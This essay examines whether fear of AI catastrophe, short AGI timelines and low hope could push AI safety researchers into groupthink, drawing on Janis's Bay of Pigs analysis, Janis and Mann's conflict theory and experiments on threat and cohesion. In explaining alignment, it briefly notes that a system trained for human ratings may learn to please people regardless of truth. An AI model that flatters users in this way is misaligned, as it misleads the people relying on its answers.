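# Existential stakes, short timelines and decision stress in AI safety

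## Janis's stress condition and the question it raises for AI safety

Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale University, used the term "groupthink" for a failure of group decision-making in which members want agreement so much that they stop appraising their alternatives realistically. He introduced the idea in a magazine article in 1971 and expanded it into a book in 1972. In the book's second edition, published in 1982, he formally included stress among the causes. He argued that a group under grave external threat is more likely to fall into groupthink if its members have little hope of finding a better solution than the one their leader favours. Some artificial intelligence (AI) safety researchers think that AI could cause human extinction within years, and doubt that anyone will find a way to prevent it in time. If Janis was right about stress, those beliefs could make them more inclined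 to agree and less inclined to examine their options, and their field may already have settled on some strategies too early.

### The Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles, trained and armed by the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), landed on Cuba's southern coast to overthrow Fidel Castro. Castro's forces defeated them within three days. President John F. Kennedy had approved the CIA's plan after several meetings with his closest advisers, among them Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, Janis ruled out stupidity as the explanation for these men's decision, given their calibre, and looked instead at how they had behaved as a group.

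The plan depended on beliefs that nobody in the room tested. The advisers assumed that obsolete B-26 bombers could destroy Castro's air force in one surprise attack, that his army was too weak to dislodge a small brigade from a beachhead, and that he could not put down the uprisings the landing was meant to set off. They also assumed, even after news of the plan began to leak, that the United States could hide its part in the invasion. Domsalla's *Groupthink Precis*, a student's notes on the 1982 edition, adds two more miscalculations from Janis's list: that the exiles' morale was high enough for them to do without American support, and that they could escape to the mountains if the landing failed.

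Some of the people involved did have doubts. Schlesinger put his objections in a memorandum to Kennedy and Rusk, then kept nearly silent in the meetings. At a birthday party Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took him aside and told him the president had made up his mind and needed everyone's help. Rusk heard objections from three officials outside the group and did not pass them on. The president asked sceptical questions himself, but he let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and when he went round the table for a final vote he did not call on Schlesinger. Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara turned out afterwards to have held quite different assumptions about the plan they had all supported.

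Janis thought the official explanation of the Bay of Pigs was incomplete, which attributed the failure to political calculation, a new administration working through an old bureaucracy, secrecy that shut out experts, and advisers' fear for their reputations. Rose (2011), in *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory*, cites a 1998 study by Roderick Kramer, who reviewed declassified documents on the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam and found evidence of political considerations, but not necessarily of groupthink.

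Janis attributed the Bay of Pigs failure to the circumstances of the deliberation rather than to the individuals, because substantially the same people handled the Cuban missile crisis eighteen months later and, in his view, handled it well. Yet the missile crisis carried a risk of nuclear war, a far worse threat than any the group faced over the Bay of Pigs. By Janis's own account, then, a group can think carefully under extreme threat, so fear alone does not show that people have stopped thinking.

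### The 1982 model

Janis arranged his theory as a causal chain. Certain conditions make a group prone to concurrence-seeking, the tendency of members to converge on a shared view and suppress their doubts. Concurrence-seeking has recognisable symptoms, which accompany defects in how the group decides, and those defects lower the chance of a good outcome.

The conditions fall into three families, which *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) sets out in full. The first is cohesion, the degree to which members value belonging to the group. Janis thought a moderate to high level of it was necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. The second is structural faults in the way the group is organised. The group is insulated from outsiders, has no tradition of impartial leadership and lacks norms that require methodical procedure, and its members share a social background and an ideology.

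Janis called the third family the provocative situational context. Its external part is high stress from a threat of loss, combined with low hope of finding a better solution than the leader's. Its internal part is temporary low self-esteem, which can be triggered by recent failures that make the members' inadequacies obvious to them, by a decision so difficult that they doubt their ability to make it, or by a moral dilemma in which every feasible course seems to violate their ethical standards.

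Janis argued that stress produces agreement because members support one another to keep their composure and self-respect. Agreeing spares them the pain of open disagreement over a risky decision. Once the group no longer appears unanimous, each member has to admit that he may be about to make a serious error and look for better information. A member with little hope of finding a better option has little reason to put up with the discomfort of searching. In 1977, Janis and Leon Mann described groupthink as a collective form of defensive avoidance, their term for escaping the strain of a hard choice by delaying it, leaving it to someone else or talking up the favoured option. They treated a loss of time differently from a loss of hope, a distinction that matters when the argument involves deadlines.

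Eight symptoms follow in the model. Two are ways the group overestimates itself, through an illusion of invulnerability and an unquestioned belief in its own morality. Two are forms of closed-mindedness, namely rationalising away warnings and stereotyping opponents. The other four concern uniformity, and all four occurred in the Bay of Pigs meetings. Members censored themselves, as Schlesinger did, took silence for consent, and put pressure on dissenters. Some also acted as "mindguards" who kept unwelcome information from the group, as Rusk did.

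The stress family was a late addition. According to *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), Janis's 1972 version of the theory had only four conditions: cohesion, insulation, partial leadership and the lack of methodical procedures. Janis then studied the Watergate cover-up, in which President Richard Nixon and his aides concealed the White House's involvement in a burglary of the Democratic Party's headquarters. From that case he inferred two more conditions, similarity of members' ideology and high stress from external threats. He also added low self-esteem, although he had not observed it in Watergate. Jeanne Longley and Dean Pruitt had complained in 1980 that Janis discussed self-esteem without giving it a place in the theory, according to McGraw Hill's textbook page *Groupthink*.

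The dating is a little less clear than this suggests, because Janis had already named crisis stress as a source of groupthink in 1971, and a diagram that Aldag and Fuller adapted from Janis and Mann's 1977 book already shows high stress with low hope. So Janis probably moved stress by stages from his explanation of groupthink into his formal list of its causes. He derived the condition from thin evidence, a handful of government decisions. One of them suggested the external part, and nothing in Esser's account of Watergate supports the internal part. Later researchers tested the condition directly, with mixed results.

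Janis nonetheless meant his theory to apply only under stress. The political scientist Alexander George, whom the McGraw Hill page quotes, regretted that Janis had not made readers see that concurrence-seeking arose under severe decisional stress. Writers who apply the word "groupthink" to any complacent committee ignore that restriction. Applying it to people who think the world may end is, on this point at least, closer to what Janis had in mind.

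### Seven signs of a defective decision

Janis listed the defects separately from the symptoms, which makes them useful to anyone who wants to judge how a group decided without first diagnosing its psychology. In the 1982 edition there are seven:

1. The group discusses only a few courses of action, often just two, and does not survey the full range.
2. It does not survey the objectives it wants to meet or the values that the choice affects.
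3. It does not re-examine the option it first preferred for risks and drawbacks that it missed.
4. It does not return to the options it rejected early, to see whether it overlooked gains or could reduce the costs.
5. Members make little attempt to get estimates of gains and losses from experts.
6. Members welcome facts and opinions that favour the preferred option and ignore the others.
7. They make no contingency plans for bureaucratic delay, political opposition or ordinary accidents.

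The 1971 article lists six of these, and Janis added the survey of objectives later. He also described the opposite behavior in the Cuban missile crisis, when Kennedy's advisers considered many alternatives, kept looking for information, reconsidered options they had first thought unacceptable and planned in detail for things going wrong.

These signs can be used to test for premature closure, which means ending the search for alternatives earlier than the remaining time and the likely gain from searching justify. Janis took part in a study of 19 international crises, which found that decisions with more of the seven defects had worse outcomes for American interests. This gives the list some support as a measure of poor process, but it is much weaker evidence of what causes poor process. When James Esser and Joanne Lindoerfer coded the official report on the 1986 *Challenger* space shuttle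 accident, they conceded that the defects they found might fit any theory of poor decision-making. If a group's survey of alternatives were incomplete, one would still need to show that stress was the reason.

Janis's choice of cases also raises the problem of hindsight bias. Paul 't Hart, a scholar of crisis decisions, objected that Janis had picked foreign policy disasters and then looked for groupthink in them. The outcome of AI development is not yet known, so an observer can judge only how a group makes its decisions. That removes hindsight bias, but also the most obvious way to find out that a group was wrong.

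### AI safety researchers and their terms

AI safety researchers study how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and many are concerned mainly with systems more capable than any that now exist. Some work in safety teams at the companies that build the most advanced models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities or at non-profit organisations such as METR, which measures what AI systems can do without human help. Others write on internet forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where people who may have no institutional post debate strategy with company staff. These groups overlap, since researchers change employers and many read and post on the same forums.

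Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions vary. In AI safety debates, a person's "timelines" are their probability estimates for when AGI or a similar milestone will arrive. Someone who puts even odds on AGI within three years has short timelines. "P(doom)" is the probability a person gives to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Two people who give the same P(doom) may still disagree, because one may count a permanent loss of human control and the other only extinction, or because they have different time periods in mind.

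Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Alignment is hard because developers reward what they can measure. For example, a system trained to get high ratings from people may learn to give answers that please them, whether or not the answers are true. Pessimists about alignment think that someone will build very capable systems before anyone solves such problems for them.

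### The argument in premises

With these terms in place, the worry about AI safety can be put as an argument with five premises:

1. AI safety researchers perceive an extreme threat, in that they give a substantial probability to a catastrophe from AI.
2. They see little time left in which to prevent it.
3. They see little hope of a better solution than those the field now favours.
4. Threat, shortage of time and lack of hope produce concurrence-seeking.
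5. Concurrence-seeking has closed strategic questions in the field early.

The strategic questions include whether people who fear AI should help build it, whether governments should halt or slow its development, whether researchers should plan on using AI systems to solve alignment, and which technical methods should get most of the money and talent. The field has closed one of these questions when its members treat one answer as settled and no longer look hard at the alternatives.

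Surveys and researchers' own writings provide evidence of what researchers believe about danger, time and hope. Whether such beliefs lead groups to seek agreement is a question for psychology. The last premise is the hardest to establish because it requires showing both that the field stopped searching too soon and that concurrence-seeking was the cause.

The fit with Janis's model is loose in several places. His stress family does not include shortage of time, so the second premise needs support from elsewhere. The premise about hope is easy to misread. Janis meant low hope of finding a better solution than the leader's, whereas a high P(doom) is a judgement about the outcome. A researcher who expects catastrophe may keep looking for other plans for that very reason. A more optimistic colleague may think the present plan will probably work and see no point in looking for another. Only the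 colleague has low hope in Janis's sense, and he may not feel threatened enough to meet the rest of Janis's condition.

Janis wrote about small, cohesive groups with a leader, whereas AI safety is a scattered field with no overall leader and no final vote. Rose cites a study of the 1999 baseball umpires' strike that suggests groupthink could occur in larger groups, but the argument is more plausible for a safety team, a funder's committee or a close circle of writers than for the whole field. In these smaller groups, a founder or a writer whom the others admire could act as the leader.

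The model's internal triggers may also have counterparts in AI safety. Researchers may feel that alignment is too hard for them, and some may regard years of work on it as a failure. An employee who fears what their AI company is building could face the kind of moral dilemma Janis described, since leaving would give up influence and staying would mean helping to build it. Part of the threat would then come from their own employer, so it would not be wholly external.

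The mismatch in mood is more serious. The Bay of Pigs advisers were overconfident, and Janis thought an illusion of invulnerability was typical of groupthink. People who expect disaster do not have that illusion. This counts against a full diagnosis, because Janis's 1989 rule, quoted in Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), is that an observer must find practically all the symptoms, along with the antecedent conditions and the defects in decision-making. The five premises are weaker. They require only that stress leads to concurrence-seeking and that concurrence-seeking cuts the search short, and a gloomy group can censor itself as readily as a confident one. But even if this weaker claim is true, it will not vindicate the whole theory, because, as Aldag points out, psychologists had described excessive conformity decades before Janis wrote.

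A rival explanation could account for the same facts. People who have little time may stop searching because the delay would do more harm than further searching could do good. One of Janis's own remedies was for leaders to encourage members to air every objection, but he admitted that this could lead to long and damaging debates when a crisis demanded an immediate solution.

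## How threat, hope and time combine

A group that has run out of hope and a group that has run out of time may both stop looking for alternatives, but they are likely to make different mistakes. Janis and Mann drew this distinction in *Decision making* (1977), as part of their conflict theory of how people choose under stress. The conflict is within one person, who is drawn both towards and away from the same course of action. This is stressful because any choice may mean losing something important. The stress grows with the number and importance of the goals the person expects to give up, and with their commitment to what they are already doing.

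Janis and Mann drew mainly on research into how people respond to warnings of floods, tornadoes, air raids and severe illness. They extended the theory to any decision that worries the person making it, including those executives make in routine meetings. AI safety researchers fall between these cases because they believe they face a disaster but deal with it through grant applications, staff meetings and research plans.

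### Four questions and five patterns

In the theory, how people cope with a threat depends on how they answer four questions. A family that hears a flood warning might answer them like this:

1. Is there a serious risk in carrying on as before? If the family thinks the river never reaches their street, they stay put and consider nothing else. Janis and Mann called this unconflicted adherence.
2. Is there a serious risk in changing course? If staying looks dangerous and leaving looks harmless, the family takes the most obvious way out without comparing it with others. This is unconflicted change.
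3. Is there a realistic hope of finding something better? If staying and leaving both look dangerous and the family cannot believe that a better option exists, they try not to think about the danger. This is defensive avoidance.
4. Is there time to look for it? If the family thinks a better option exists but the water is already in the next street, they become frantic, glance at the most obvious possibilities and seize the first that seems to promise escape. This is hypervigilance.

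A family that answers yes to all four questions searches thoroughly and weighs the consequences before choosing. Janis and Mann called this vigilance and gave seven criteria for it, which are largely the opposites of Janis's seven defects. For instance, a vigilant person looks hard for new information and takes account of expert judgement even when it goes against the option they first preferred. Janis and Mann suggested rating each criterion from zero to ten, so a person can be vigilant in some respects and careless in others.

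On this account, fear can sometimes help judgement. Moderate stress produces the most careful search for options, provided that the person expects to find a satisfactory way out. People under little stress do not bother to search, and people under extreme stress search badly. This might explain why Kennedy's advisers deliberated well during the Cuban missile crisis, although it is odd to call the stress of a possible nuclear war moderate.

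Extreme stakes could also lead someone to stop looking for options without feeling inner conflict or stress. If a researcher thinks that the present course leads to extinction, the drawbacks of almost any alternative may look trivial. She would then see a serious risk in carrying on and none in changing, and the theory predicts that she will take the most prominent alternative without comparing it with others. A campaigner would fit this pattern if he became convinced that governments must halt AI development and never asked what drawbacks a halt might have or whether a narrower measure would work as well. So would an engineer who joins an AI company to make it safer without considering whether he could do more elsewhere.

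### Losing hope and losing time

Defensive avoidance and hypervigilance both begin with a severe conflict, where every option seems to carry a serious risk. People who have lost hope of finding anything better than the least objectionable option stop attending to signs of danger. People who still hope for something better but think they have too little time remain extremely tense and search hastily.

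Groupthink is a collective form of defensive avoidance, which people fall into when they lose hope of finding a better option. If the members of a group believe they cannot improve on the leader's plan, they can emphasize its merits to one another.

Short timelines alone are therefore a reason to expect hurry, not groupthink. The 1977 theory only partly supports the premise that threat, shortage of time and lack of hope produce concurrence-seeking, because it supports the claim about hope but not the one about time. People who are short of time may still end their search early, but they need not have suppressed any doubts.

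Other accounts of Janis's ideas separate the two less clearly. Aldag, for example, thinks Janis meant groupthink to apply when severe threats and, often, a shortage of time prevent careful thought. So Janis may have thought that time mattered to groupthink too, even if it has a different effect in the 1977 theory.

### Four imaginary researchers

Imagine four researchers on a team whose leader wants to use today's AI systems to help align more powerful ones. All four think this plan could fail disastrously. They also think abandoning it would be risky, because the team would lose two years of work and perhaps its influence over the company. They disagree about whether the team could find a better plan and how soon AGI will arrive.

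| Researcher | Hope of a better plan | Expects AGI in | Predicted pattern | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | High | 15 years | Vigilance | She reads critics of the plan, goes back to proposals the team rejected and writes down which results would change her mind. |
| Tom | High | 2 years | Hypervigilance | He takes up a promising proposal after a quick look, drops it for another a month later and rarely works out the costs of either. |
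| Ines | Low | 15 years | Defensive avoidance | She postpones reviews of the plan, says that strategy is the head's job, or praises the plan more warmly than its results justify. |
| Karl | Low | 2 years | Defensive avoidance, perhaps with some hypervigilance | He works hard on the plan, calls it the only option and gets irritated when a colleague wants to discuss others. |

Karl is the hardest to place. Janis and Mann's diagram puts the question about hope before the one about time, so someone who has no hope of finding a better option never reaches the second. But *Strategic Organizational Decisions and Stress* (Tait, 1986), a master's thesis that tested the theory on company executives, describes hypervigilant people as beginning to lose hope of finding a solution in time. Karl may be pessimistic for the same reason. If he would start searching given ten more years, the deadline is stopping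 him. Otherwise, more time would not help, and he needs some reason to think a better plan exists.

The prediction for Tom is probably too strong. The theory came from emergencies in which people often had hours or minutes, and two years is long enough for a team to compare several research plans. In the theory, behavior depends on whether a person thinks there is enough time to search, not on when the danger arrives. Tom would be more likely to fit the table's prediction if he had to choose before a grant deadline or a model release next month. Even then, his choice might be a good one, since a hurried search sometimes works well.

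A team of people like Ines would look much like Janis's picture of groupthink. A team of people like Tom could also agree quickly, because everyone grabbed the same obvious option. To tell these teams apart, an observer would have to find out whether members had unvoiced doubts, and asking them might not settle it. Janis's 1971 article describes the suppression of critical thought in groupthink as non-deliberate. Members have absorbed the group's norms and are inclined to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes, so they may sincerely report that they have no doubts.

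### Hope and the nuclear threat

Janis (1986), in *Problems of International Crisis Management in the Nuclear Age*, applied the theory to nuclear war, another danger that could destroy civilisation, and argued that any discussion of it had to begin with hope. People without hope, he wrote, will not want to think, talk or hear about the danger. He included his own profession, arguing that without hope researchers would not study how to resolve conflicts, and teachers would not try to educate people about the threat or about political action that might reduce it.

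Janis used "hope" more broadly here than in his 1982 model of groupthink. He seems to have meant hope that people can do anything about the danger, not just hope of improving on a leader's plan. A high P(doom) is much closer to a loss of hope in this broader sense, so it is somewhat more reasonable to apply his ideas to pessimists about AI.

However, Janis also predicted in the essay that people without hope would fall silent, and the most visible pessimists in AI safety do not fit this prediction. Some people with a high P(doom) write about extinction constantly. The prediction might still hold for people who lost hope and left the field, since a survey of current researchers would miss them. It might also hold in a narrower form, if people who talk freely about extinction avoid evidence that their own research plan is failing. Both possibilities are plausible, but how much a person talks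 about doom is not evidence for either.

*Coping with serious threat*, a Yale University experiment, tested the claim about hope directly, also using nuclear war as the threat. In the first session, subjects completed a survey on how they saw the threat and how involved they were in confronting it. In the second, they watched a film that made the threat vivid. Half received a message meant to raise their hope of averting a nuclear war, and the other half received a control message. Another survey then measured their support for various nuclear arms policies and their tendencies to avoid the threat and to act to reduce it.

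The design was sensible, because everyone saw the film and only the message differed. If the theory was right, participants with more hope should have avoided the topic less and thought more about alternatives to the arms race. But there was no evidence that the message made anyone more hopeful, so the experiment could neither support the theory nor count against it. One message may be too weak to change what people believe about something as large as nuclear war, and beliefs about AI catastrophe could be just as hard to shift in a laboratory. Even if the message had worked, the experiment would have tested only the claim about hope, because it did not vary how much time participants thought they had.

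### Why the theory is hard to test

Janis and Mann acknowledged that nobody had yet run an experiment designed to test the theory definitively. Much of their evidence came from analyses of past decisions, such as Admiral Kimmel's failure at Pearl Harbor, which they treated as a case of defensive avoidance. In a 1969 experiment by Mann, Janis and a colleague, students had to choose between a foul taste and a loud noise, and their heart rates were highest when they announced their choice. Janis and Mann concluded that having to decide is stressful, but Tait points out that dread of the taste or the noise would explain the result equally well. Similarly, AI safety researchers may find the danger distressing without finding it hard to choose between plans.

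By 1986 Tait knew of only one published attempt to test the theory itself. While Mount St Helens was threatening to erupt, Perry, Lindell and Green had interviewed 230 people who lived at three distances from it. They expected those who lived closer to see more risk, and so to cope differently. But people at all three distances saw much the same risk, so the researchers had nothing to compare. They still claimed support for the theory, because everyone seemed to perceive high risk and to be looking for information. Tait dismissed this as a classification made after the fact.

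Tait's own study used questionnaires from executives of 263 manufacturing companies that had recently opened or expanded a plant or were planning to. She asked how much stress they had felt and how they had made the decision, and expected those under moderate stress to have been the most vigilant. Only the number of sites they considered followed the predicted curve, rising with stress and then falling, and the effect was weak. Care increased with stress on two other measures, with highly stressed executives more likely to re-examine their alternatives and to estimate the risks and costs. The amount of information they gathered was not clearly related to stress. Tait ran 24 statistical tests with a lenient threshold, at which chance alone would produce two or three positive results. She found five and had little confidence in any of them.

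Tait's study is less useful for the question about AI safety because she combined time pressure with felt stress, risk and importance in a single scale, so the results cannot show what time pressure does by itself. She also dropped the scale's only question about hope, which asked how confident the executives had been of finding an optimal solution. The study therefore tests whether extreme stress harms decisions in general, but does not show whether lost hope and lost time harm them differently. Aldag had also objected in 1980 that most of the theory's well-supported cases, such as fleeing a fire or facing major surgery, involved far more stress than executives usually feel, so Tait's subjects may not have been under enough stress to test the theory.

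She suggested that the usual causal order might sometimes be reversed, because a lack of workable options can itself cause extreme stress. This suggestion deserves more attention than her results. A researcher who has searched for years and found only two bad plans would be highly stressed and have a short list of options. An observer who met him then might wrongly conclude that stress had cut his search short.

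Tait's most serious criticism is that the four defective patterns look almost the same on the seven criteria of vigilance. In Janis and Mann's table of how people in each pattern perform, unconflicted adherence differs from defensive avoidance on only one criterion. Hypervigilant people vary on three, so their results sometimes match those of people who are avoiding the problem. An observer who scored Tom and Ines on the criteria alone could easily give them the same marks. To distinguish them, the observer would need to see what they do instead of searching, such as whether they postpone the decision or jump from one plan to another.

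Tait concluded that the theory may be untestable. Janis and Mann meant it only for decisions with real consequences, and it would be unethical to put people under real, extreme stress for an experiment. Janis and Mann would probably distrust self-reports too, because the theory holds that people under great stress deceive themselves. That leaves case studies, in which researchers can find what they expect. Tait describes one by Brecher, who had two coders analyse accounts of Israel's 1967 and 1973 crises. Brecher found that leaders considered alternatives more carefully as stress rose to moderate levels and less carefully once it became intense. This fits the theory but comes from two crises in one country. Laboratory studies of groups under milder threats are easier to control, but their results may not carry over to people who fear for their lives.

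### Anxiety as the only cause

Anxiety alone might be enough to explain groupthink. Chapman (2006), in *Anxiety and defective decision making*, argued that a difficult decision makes a group anxious and that its members want to reduce the anxiety, perhaps without realising it. They use common defence mechanisms, which an observer sees as the symptoms of groupthink. For instance, rationalising away a warning is one of Janis's symptoms and also a familiar defence against an unwelcome thought. Chapman's argument synthesises earlier research and offers no new data, so it does not strengthen the weak evidence for Janis and Mann's theory.

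In Chapman's account, short timelines and pessimism about alignment could both lead to early agreement, because both can make people anxious. Janis and Mann would expect early agreement only from pessimism. If the danger frightens Ruth, Janis and Mann would still expect her to search carefully, because she has hope and time. Chapman would expect a group of people like her to agree too early unless something else in their situation prevented it.

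The missile crisis looks like a counterexample to Chapman, since Kennedy's advisers must have been anxious and yet deliberated well. Chapman can reply that something about the way they worked kept their anxiety from having its usual effect. This may be correct, but it is only informative if one can say beforehand which features of a group prevent that effect. Otherwise any anxious group that decides well can be called an exception.

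The two accounts also lead to different advice. Chapman recommends that groups learn to recognise their anxiety and discuss it openly, alongside the usual methods for improving decisions. Under Janis and Mann's theory, this might lower the stress but would probably not be enough for people who still see no better plan, or no time to look for one.

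## What threat does to group decisions

Researchers on groupthink were slow to test the effect of threat by making some groups uneasy and comparing their decisions with those of groups left alone. By 1992, six experiments had varied several of Janis's conditions together, usually cohesion along with leadership or the rules for discussion. Directive leaders and instructions to limit debate made groups propose fewer solutions or disagree less, but the imposed conditions did not lead to worse decisions in any of the six. The only stress came from the story the groups worked on, such as a school with money troubles and a possible teachers' strike, and participants lost nothing if they handled the school's crisis badly.

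### Cameras and name tags

Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, gave participants something to lose. They put 180 undergraduates into groups of three and asked each group to advise a factory. Output on an assembly line for car instrument panels had fallen below standard because work kept piling up in front of Joe, an ageing man with limited abilities. A standard key scores solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scores 1, since none are available. Most groups drift towards removing Joe from his station, which scores 3. The study used this obvious answer as a substitute for a leader's favoured plan. Promoting Joe scores 4, and rotating the workers every hour so that nothing piles up scores 7.

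The researchers told some groups that they would film the discussion and use the tapes of badly functioning groups for training on campus and at companies. A camera stood in plain view. They told the other groups only that the session was a trial of a new case. The researchers also varied cohesion. Some groups wore name tags with a team name, such as Barracuda or Rattler, and spent five minutes listing what their members had in common. The rest had no team name and listed their members' differences.

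The table shows the average solution score in each condition and members' ratings, from 1 to 7, of how apprehensive, tense and stressed they had felt.

| Condition | Solution quality | Reported threat |
|---|---|---|
| Threat and cohesion | 2.39 | 2.47 |
| Threat only | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Cohesion only | 3.40 | 2.01 |
| Neither | 2.32 | 2.38 |

Janis's theory predicts bad decisions when a group is both threatened and cohesive, and those groups did score below the obvious answer on average. Groups that were threatened but not cohesive made the best decisions. Turner and colleagues had expected this kind of threat to help by itself, because it gives people a reason to try harder. Groups with neither threat nor cohesion did as badly as those with both. Janis had suggested that members of a loose group under no pressure would bargain to get their own way instead of solving the problem.

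Only the differences between the threat-only groups and the two worst conditions were statistically significant. Cohesive groups scored a point lower with the camera than without it, but that difference was not significant, so this experiment alone did not establish that threat harms a cohesive group.

The symptoms of groupthink also did not cluster as the theory predicts. Members of threatened groups listed more favourable thoughts about their solution, which the researchers counted as rationalisation, but they also said they were slightly less annoyed by dissent. Cohesive groups were more confident and thought their solution less risky, but their members felt more comfortable raising awkward points, which is the opposite of self-censorship. These are self-reports, which are weak evidence about groupthink.

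The reported feelings are harder to explain. Members of the threat-only groups said they felt the least threatened, and members of groups with no camera and no team name reported feeling almost as threatened as members of the filmed, cohesive groups. Turner and colleagues note that people often deny feeling threatened. However, the two conditions with the most reported strain also produced the worst decisions. Strain may have harmed the decisions, but members answered the questions after the discussion, so a bad discussion may equally have left them uneasy. The differences were small, and every condition averaged below 2.5 out of 7.

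### An excuse for failing

A second experiment, with 72 students, tested only whether the name tags and the lists made groups cohesive, and they did on two established questionnaires. The third experiment tested why threat might harm cohesive groups. The researchers divided 123 students into 41 groups and gave every group the name tags and the list of similarities. Some groups worked without a camera. Others faced the camera and signed a release form for the tape. The experimenter showed them a photograph of another group with black squares over the faces, so they knew that no viewer would recognise them.

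The remaining groups faced the same camera while synthesiser music played. The experimenter told them that the music would probably distract them and hurt their performance. The researchers had already tried the music on 40 other groups and found that it made no difference. A sign in view of the camera let anyone watching the tape know about the music, so these groups had a public excuse if they did badly.

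Groups without a camera averaged 3.66, filmed groups without music 2.17, and filmed groups with music 3.68. The music had not calmed the groups that heard it. They reported a threat level of 15.4 on a scale from 5 to 35, compared with 14.7 for the other filmed groups and 11.2 for the unfilmed groups. Being able to blame the music seems to have changed what a failure would imply about the group. Turner and colleagues concluded that groupthink is a joint effort to protect a good image of the group. On their account, people who doubt that they can succeed may undermine their own performance to have something to blame, and a group that already has an excuse can get on with the problem.

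The researchers thought it unlikely that the music had motivated the groups, given the pretest and earlier research with the same technique. Still, the result comes from about 14 groups per condition working on one puzzle about a factory, and it is only modestly significant (p < .04). It is good evidence that threat can harm a cohesive group's decision and that an excuse can prevent the harm, but it does not show how large or how common either effect is.

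The experiments also complicate the idea that threat ends a search too soon. In the third one, groups without a camera finished in about 20 minutes, while filmed groups took 26 minutes without music and 29 with it. In both experiments, members of threatened groups were somewhat less likely to say that they had stopped looking once they found an acceptable solution. Threat had no effect on how many alternatives members listed. In the first experiment, the rejected options listed by members of the filmed, cohesive groups scored 2.93 on average, better than the 2.39 for the solutions those groups adopted. The comparison is rough because individuals listed the rejected options afterwards from memory, but it suggests that these groups rejected better ideas than the ones they adopted. If research teams fail in the same way, counting the proposals that a team considered will not reveal it.

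### Danger and the fear of looking bad

The camera threatened people with embarrassment, which is far less serious than extinction. Turner and colleagues used it because they followed Janis, who in 1982 defined threat as a possible loss of self-esteem and as fear of failure or defeat. He also thought that other threats, such as financial loss, might produce groupthink, and Turner and colleagues called for research into which ones do. Park et al. (2023) use the term "social evaluative threat" for the prospect of a negative judgement, which the groups in front of the camera faced, and argue that people can feel it as members of a group as well as individually.

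How a group in danger responds to an objection may depend on whether the objection reflects badly on its members. If villagers learn that their dam may burst, a neighbour who points out a flaw in the evacuation plan is helping them. They did not build the dam, and nobody will think less of them if it fails. The same objection could save the engineers who designed the dam, but it also implies that their work was poor, so they may not want to hear it.

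The distinction also matters in research on political attitudes. Crawford (2017) reviewed research on whether conservatives react to threat more strongly than liberals do. The evidence was strongest when "threat" meant physical harm and researchers measured conservatism by people's social views, and much more mixed otherwise. That finding is not about group decisions, but it is a reason to doubt that all threats have the same effect.

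AI safety researchers face both kinds of threat. Extinction is a danger, and the thought that five years of their own work have done nothing to reduce it threatens their self-esteem. That thought may hurt more because the danger is so great. Turner and colleagues' explanation applies directly only to the threat to self-esteem. It implies that a researcher with a P(doom) of 90% who belongs to no particular school has less reason to dismiss criticism than one with a P(doom) of 5% who founded a famous team whose method is under attack. Pessimism might even protect such a team's image, if its members can say that nobody could have succeeded.

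Some of Janis's cases fit this reading. Nixon's aides feared exposure rather than death. The psychologist Bertram Raven, whom Turner and colleagues cite, traced groupthink in the Nixon White House to the aides' intense wish to belong and to their low political self-esteem, since none of them had ever won an election. Kennedy's advisers faced the danger of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis and deliberated well. But two cases are weak evidence, and one researcher has argued that Kennedy's group also fell into groupthink during that crisis.

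### Threat and structure in the historical cases

That researcher was Clark McCauley, who re-examined Janis's seven cases in a 1989 study that Esser summarises. He split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers first agreed that they needed a tough military response, and McCauley classed this quick agreement as groupthink. They then carefully compared the possible forms of that response and chose a naval blockade. The advisers made both decisions under the same threat within a fortnight but handled the second much better, so the threat alone cannot explain the difference.

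Across the eight cases, McCauley found that situational conditions, including time pressure, did not predict which decisions involved groupthink. The best predictors were the group's insulation, a leader who promoted his own option, and members with similar backgrounds. He also found that some members went along with the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam decisions in public without being persuaded. In the other four groupthink cases, members came to believe in the decision, as Janis expected.

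Philip Tetlock and four colleagues reached a similar result in 1992 with a more systematic method. They took ten decisions, Janis's seven and three more that he had suggested, and sorted a fixed set of statements about group behavior by how well each one fitted historians' accounts of the group. They then compared the resulting descriptions with ideal profiles of groupthink and vigilance. All seven of Janis's classifications held up. Neville Chamberlain's cabinet, which appeased Nazi Germany, matched the groupthink profile. President Carter's attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran failed badly but did not match that profile, so a poor outcome does not prove a poor process.

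Tetlock's group also estimated the strength of each link in Janis's causal chain. They found strong links from structural and procedural faults to concurrence-seeking, from concurrence-seeking to the symptoms, and from the symptoms to defective decisions. The links from cohesion and from provocative situational context, the category that includes threat and low hope, were weak. The group proposed a simpler model that left out both factors.

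This is the most direct evidence against the idea that threat and lost hope drive groups to agree, but it has limits. Ten cases are very few for a statistical model with several links, and the historians' descriptions are open to hindsight bias. Janis chose his cases from wars, crises and scandals, so most of the groups were under some stress. A condition that is nearly always present cannot distinguish good decisions from bad ones, even if it contributes to the bad ones. Cohesion had this problem in McCauley's set, since all eight groups were cohesive, and threat may have had it too.

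A case from outside government supports the emphasis on procedure. In 1984 a jury acquitted the carmaker John DeLorean of drug trafficking. Christopher Neck and Gregory Moorhead found five of Janis's seven conditions for groupthink in the jury room, including high stress, but no symptoms of groupthink or signs of defective decision-making. They mainly credited the jury's methodical procedures. The jury also had no leader pushing a preferred verdict, so the case cannot show whether the procedures or the lack of such a leader protected it. It does show that stress, insulation and cohesion together need not lead to groupthink.

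The *Challenger* launch is the best case on the other side. Esser and Lindoerfer coded 88 statements, and twice as many pointed towards groupthink as away from it. The balance shifted further towards groupthink during the last day before the launch and stayed there. They found some evidence of high stress but little evidence that the leader favoured one option or that members had similar backgrounds, which is the opposite of what McCauley would predict. Other studies of the launch did find that the leaders promoted their own option. Without a comparable launch that went well, nobody can tell from this single disaster whether the stress made a difference.

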